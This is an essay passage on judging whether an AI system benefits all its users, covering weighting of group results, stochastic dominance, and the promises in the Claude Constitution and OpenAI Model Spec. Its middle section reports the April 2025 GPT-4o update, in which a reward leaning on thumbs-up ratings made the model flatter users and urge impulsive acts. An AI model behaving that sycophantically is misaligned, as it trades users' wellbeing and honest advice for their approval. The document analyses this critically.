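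Collecting more votes from small groups avoids that assumption. To get 1,000 votes in Swahili for each of ten leading systems, Arena would need only 5,000 comparisons, since each comparison counts towards two systems. That would be enough to detect large differences, but not to separate systems as close as those now at the top of the overall list.

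## Checking a claim that a system is broadly beneficial

Developers usually describe a system as good for its users, or for everyone, which is a broader claim than a high leaderboard rank. This broader claim can mean at least five things: the system is better on average, better for most users, better for every group, harmful to no group, or better than having no such system.

Suppose an assistant's users are 45 coders, 40 office workers and 15 patients. Compared with having no assistant, each coder saves 10 hours a month and each office worker saves 6, but each patient loses 2 dealing with the consequences of acting on wrong answers. The table shows how five possible updates would change the hours saved.

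| Update | Each coder | Each office worker | Each patient | Average change | Claims that hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −1 | +1.25 | Better on average |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | −8 | −0.35 | Better for most users |
| 3 | +3 | 0 | 0 | +1.35 | Better on average; harmful to no group |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | The first four |
| 5 | −2 | −1 | +3 | −0.85 | Better than no assistant for every group |

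Update 4 would still leave patients an hour a month worse off than with no assistant, even though it looks ideal. Update 5 is the only one that leaves every group better off than with no assistant, although it makes most people worse off than they were before the update. On average, people are better off with the assistant than without it after any of the five updates, so readers learn little from that claim unless the developer also says which groups it holds for.

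Group averages can hide individual losses in the same way. If one in ten members of every group gains 20 hours and the rest each lose one, every group gains an average of 1.1 hours per member, even though 90% of users lose time.

### The order of the checks

An evaluator can easily pick whichever meaning of "broadly beneficial" fits the numbers, so they should write down five things before looking at the results.

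1. The population. It has to stay the same throughout the comparison. Before any update, the average user of the assistant saves 6.6 hours. If update 4 arrives while the mix of users shifts to 35 coders, 35 office workers and 30 patients, the average falls to 6 hours, although every group has gained.
2. The unit, such as a person, a request or an hour of work.
3. The comparison. This may be the previous version, a rival or no system at all. If the rule uses rankings, the full list of rivals matters too. Gordienko and colleagues ranked language models by their average place on accuracy, speed and length of output, and found cases in 44 of 57 exam subjects where adding one model reversed the order of two others.
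4. The scale, including when to measure. A user's opinion of an answer may change within a week.
5. The rule for combining the results.

The evaluator should next check whether the new system dominates the one it is compared with. If it does, the evaluator doesn't need to settle the weights, at least for the voters on the list. Otherwise, the evaluator should vary the weights and see which verdicts stay the same.

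Whatever the outcome, the evaluator should publish each group's result with its margin of error. If a group's success rate is 70% on 100 pass-or-fail tasks with the old version and 70% on another 100 with the new one, the data cannot rule out a drop of about 11 percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level. Anyone who claims that the update harmed nobody in this group should therefore state how large a harm the test could have missed. Testing many groups can also produce false alarms. If an update changes nothing and the evaluator checks 20 groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will appear to do worse.

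### Varying the weights

In the running example, fix office documents at one third of the weight and let c be the weight on coding, with the rest on health questions. The three averages are then

A: 46.7 + 40c  
B: 58.7 + 5c  
C: 68 − 20c

C leads at equal weights, but A overtakes it once c passes about 0.356, a shift of just over two percentage points of weight from health questions to coding. B never leads on this line, because A passes B at 0.343, before B passes C at 0.373.

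B can lead only if office documents get more than about 40.5% of the weight. With weights of 12/80/8, for example, it scores 64.4, against 62.8 for C and 60.8 for A. All three systems tie when the weights are roughly 32/41/27. Those weights are fairly close to equal, so three people with only slightly different priorities could each pick a different winner.

C wins under 49% of all possible sets of weights, A under 41% and B under 10%. These shares are a poor reason to choose C because they depend on assuming that every set of weights is equally reasonable, including one that gives health questions 95% of the weight. Counting every conceivable task equally involves the same kind of assumption.

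A better approach is to consider all the weights somebody would defend and, as in Sen's partial comparability, keep only the verdicts that hold under all of them. The result is a partial ordering, which ranks only some pairs of options.

C's lead over A is 30 × (health weight − coding weight) + 4 × (documents weight). Anyone who thinks health questions matter at least as much as coding must therefore put C above A, whatever they think about office documents. They can still disagree about how B compares with A or with C, since C beats B at equal weights and B beats C at 10/80/10. The partial ordering therefore ranks only one pair, C above A, but that is enough for a buyer choosing between those two.

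The difficulty is who decides which weightings are reasonable. If every weighting is allowed, systems can be ranked only by dominance, which ranks none of them in this example. Allowing only one weighting gives a complete ranking, but people will then disagree about which weighting to use. Publishing the range of allowed weightings at least lets readers see which verdicts depend on that range.

### Comparing whole distributions

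Dominance compares each voter's result under one system with the same voter's result under another. Stochastic dominance compares the distribution of results across voters, ignoring which voter gets which result. One system has first-order stochastic dominance over another if, for every score, at least as large a share of voters reaches it, and for some score a larger share does. Anyone who prefers higher scores and treats voters alike must then prefer that system.

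Second-order dominance also assumes that an extra point matters at least as much to someone worse off as to someone better off. When voters are weighted equally, the test is to sort each system's scores from lowest to highest and compare the running totals.

| System | Lowest score | Lowest two added | All three added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 100 | 180 |
| B | 55 | 115 | 181 |
| C | 50 | 114 | 184 |

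B and C both have higher totals than A in every column, so they dominate it in this sense. If the three tasks count equally, A cannot rank ahead of either one at any degree of aversion to inequality, from the plain sum to maximin. Neither B nor C dominates the other, which is why the earlier choice between them depended on the degree of aversion.

Stochastic dominance does not show that nobody was harmed. If an update moves one user from 40 to 85 and another from 80 to 45, the sorted scores rise from 40 and 80 to 45 and 85. The new distribution dominates the old one, but the second user has lost 35 points.

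In papers from 2023 and 2024, the statistician Christoph Jansen and colleagues developed a version for benchmarks that include both measures with meaningful gaps, such as accuracy, and measures that give only an order. The evaluator states which orders and which comparisons of gaps to trust. One system dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function that fits those statements. This resembles Sen's method, with utility functions in place of weights. They use the term "front" for the set of systems that no other system strictly dominates.

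The tasks in a benchmark are only a sample, so Jansen and colleagues test whether the data can rule out that a rival dominates a given system. The test randomly reassigns results between the two systems many times and checks how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the observed one. If the test rules out dominance by every rival, that is good evidence that the system belongs on the front. The researchers also examine how much of the data could be unrepresentative before this conclusion no longer holds.

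Being on the front shows only that no rival is better on every acceptable view, and a front can include most of the candidates. Small samples also limit what the test can show. A simple version of it swaps the two systems' results task by task, so three tasks allow only eight arrangements. If the two systems were equally good, a given one would still have a one-in-eight chance of leading on all three tasks, so the running example could never pass at the usual 5% level.

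### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

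OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made a model more sycophantic. The company trains its models on several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

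Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. The honest answer earns the higher reward until ratings make up 37.5% of the weight. Three changes that each shifted 15% of the weight towards ratings would all seem harmless in separate tests, but together they would give the flattering answer the higher reward.

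Before the launch, offline tests looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway because users seemed to like it, and later described this as "the wrong call".

The checks above would have exposed part of the problem. The comparison was clear enough, since the A/B test compared the update with the existing version. But the testers had doubts, so the update was not ahead on every kind of evidence, and somebody had to justify giving users' approval more weight than the testers' judgment. OpenAI's launch checks also included no test for sycophancy, so there was no measured result on it to include, whatever weights were chosen.

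The choice of measures was probably the most serious weakness. The A/B test relied on ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, all of which can reward a model for pleasing people. A user who is encouraged by the chatbot to send a furious message may well click thumbs-up, so separate results for each user group might have looked as favourable as the average. Asking the same people a week later whether the advice had helped would have been more informative. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It published no figures from the A/B test in either account, so outsiders cannot tell how much users liked the update or whether some groups disliked it.

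OpenAI also changed its launch rule, committing to block a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative. This seems right for serious harms, but it also gives a few testers a great deal of influence over matters of taste, and it cannot stop a problem that nobody is looking for.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

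OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then restored it after some Plus and Pro subscribers complained that they wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and the company wanted to concentrate on the models most people use.

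The 0.1% figure is hard to interpret on its own. In a service with 500 million users, it would be half a million people. It measures daily use, so it leaves out people who used GPT-4o once or twice a week on the days they didn't use it. Its meaning also depends on who could choose GPT-4o. If only paying users could select it and one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those able to choose it.

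The retirement could easily have left users better off on average. If every other user gained one minute a month from OpenAI's more focused work, each GPT-4o user would have to lose more than 999 minutes a month, or nearly 17 hours, for the average to fall. Most users could also have gained, although OpenAI offered no measurement of this. The claim that the retirement harmed no group is much harder to defend, because OpenAI expected losing GPT-4o to frustrate some people.

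How much those people lost is disputed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users were in revolt, partly because the newer model seemed cold. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* quotes one user on X who called GPT-4o "a vital accessibility aid" and cites another who said it supported people with chronic illness, disabilities and neurodivergence. Posts from a campaign to save a model do not show how common such needs were, but they identify a group whose results an evaluator should have reported separately. If the loss was serious for them, supporters of limited aggregation would doubt that a minute each for everybody else could outweigh it.

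The sycophantic update, however, showed that people can like a model that is bad for them, so users' attachment to GPT-4o does not prove that keeping it would have served them. The update does not prove that those users were mistaken, either. An evaluator could have followed people who relied on GPT-4o, some of whom kept it longer than others, and compared how they were doing after several months.

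OpenAI also had options besides keeping the model or removing it. It had added a "Friendly" style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm to the newer models, and it could have run a blind comparison to test whether GPT-4o's users found these an adequate replacement. GPT-4o remained available to software developers. According to OpenAI, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use it within customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, seven weeks longer than other ChatGPT users. Giving the same extension to people who depended on the model would have reduced their loss, at some cost to OpenAI.

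### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Both companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave and whom they should benefit. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for its general-access Claude models. It distinguishes the people Claude acts for, mainly users and the businesses that build products on Claude, from others whose interests Claude should consider. When Claude negotiates for a user, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

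Anthropic wants Claude to benefit operators and users and, through them, "the world at large". That benefit includes people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wants. If a user's wishes conflict with the wellbeing of third parties or society, Claude should do what is most beneficial, like a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others.

The two halves of that sentence can lead to different verdicts. Suppose one response gives the user 10 units of benefit and does 2 units of harm to a third party, while another gives the user 3 units of benefit and harms nobody. The first has the higher net benefit, 8 against 3. But if 2 units of harm violate the equivalent of a safety code, a contractor would have to choose the second. To test whether Claude meets the standard, an evaluator would first have to decide which harms count as violations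 and how to weigh the rest.

Askell and colleagues mostly leave such weighing to Claude's judgment. They explain that fixed rules can fail in situations nobody foresaw, and accept that relying on judgment makes behaviour harder to predict and evaluate. This trade-off is reasonable for an assistant that meets many new situations, but it means two evaluators could examine the same conversations, use different weights and reach opposite conclusions about whether Claude was beneficial.

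Some of the wording is easier to test. Anthropic wants people to leave their conversations "feeling better off", which a survey could measure for each group of users. A survey straight after the conversation would not be enough, as the GPT-4o update shows. Askell and colleagues also accept reliance on Claude only where the person would endorse it on reflection, and an evaluator could ask users about that some weeks later.

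OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's values to handle situations their instructions do not cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users direct the model within limits set by developers and OpenAI, and that "care" includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

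The new Spec also addresses the gap between approval and benefit. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage criticising models that optimise for "immediate approval". The model should consider how users might respond if they had time to think or learned of consequences they had overlooked. It may raise such points, but it should not treat its prediction of what users would eventually think as a decision they have already made. An evaluator could test this by recording what users choose before and after the model raises a concern, and which choice they later prefer.

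OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes broad benefit to humanity as the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. OpenAI argues that a model trained to obey only the instructions it considered good for society would put the company in charge of judging morality for everyone. That is a strong reason to limit what models decide for themselves. But even if a model followed the Spec perfectly, this would not show that OpenAI had met its goal, which depends on prices, access and effects on people who never use the model.

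OpenAI tests compliance with the Spec through its Model Spec Evals, released in March 2026. The evals use a small number of examples to cover as many of the document's statements as possible, and OpenAI reports the results by section. They help find rules that a model breaks. But the examples represent statements in the Spec, so a rule that matters in a million conversations a day may have no more examples than a rule that rarely comes up. A high compliance score therefore cannot show that most users are better off.

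Examples show how a developer weighs competing aims only when those aims conflict. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledged that the company's overall goals were "too broad to dictate specific actions" when they conflicted, and offered more concrete instructions for such cases. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new version's examples, several principles support the same answer, so the examples do not show what the model should do in difficult cases.

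Either company could make a narrower promise that outsiders could check. For example, it could promise that in each of the 20 languages with the most users, the share of people who still think a month later that the model's advice helped them is no more than two percentage points lower than with the previous version. If that share is near 70%, checking one language to that precision would take about 6,500 people for each version, and more to keep the risk of a false alarm low across all 20. A company with hundreds of millions of users could do that, but it would also have to find out how the advice affected people outside the conversation.
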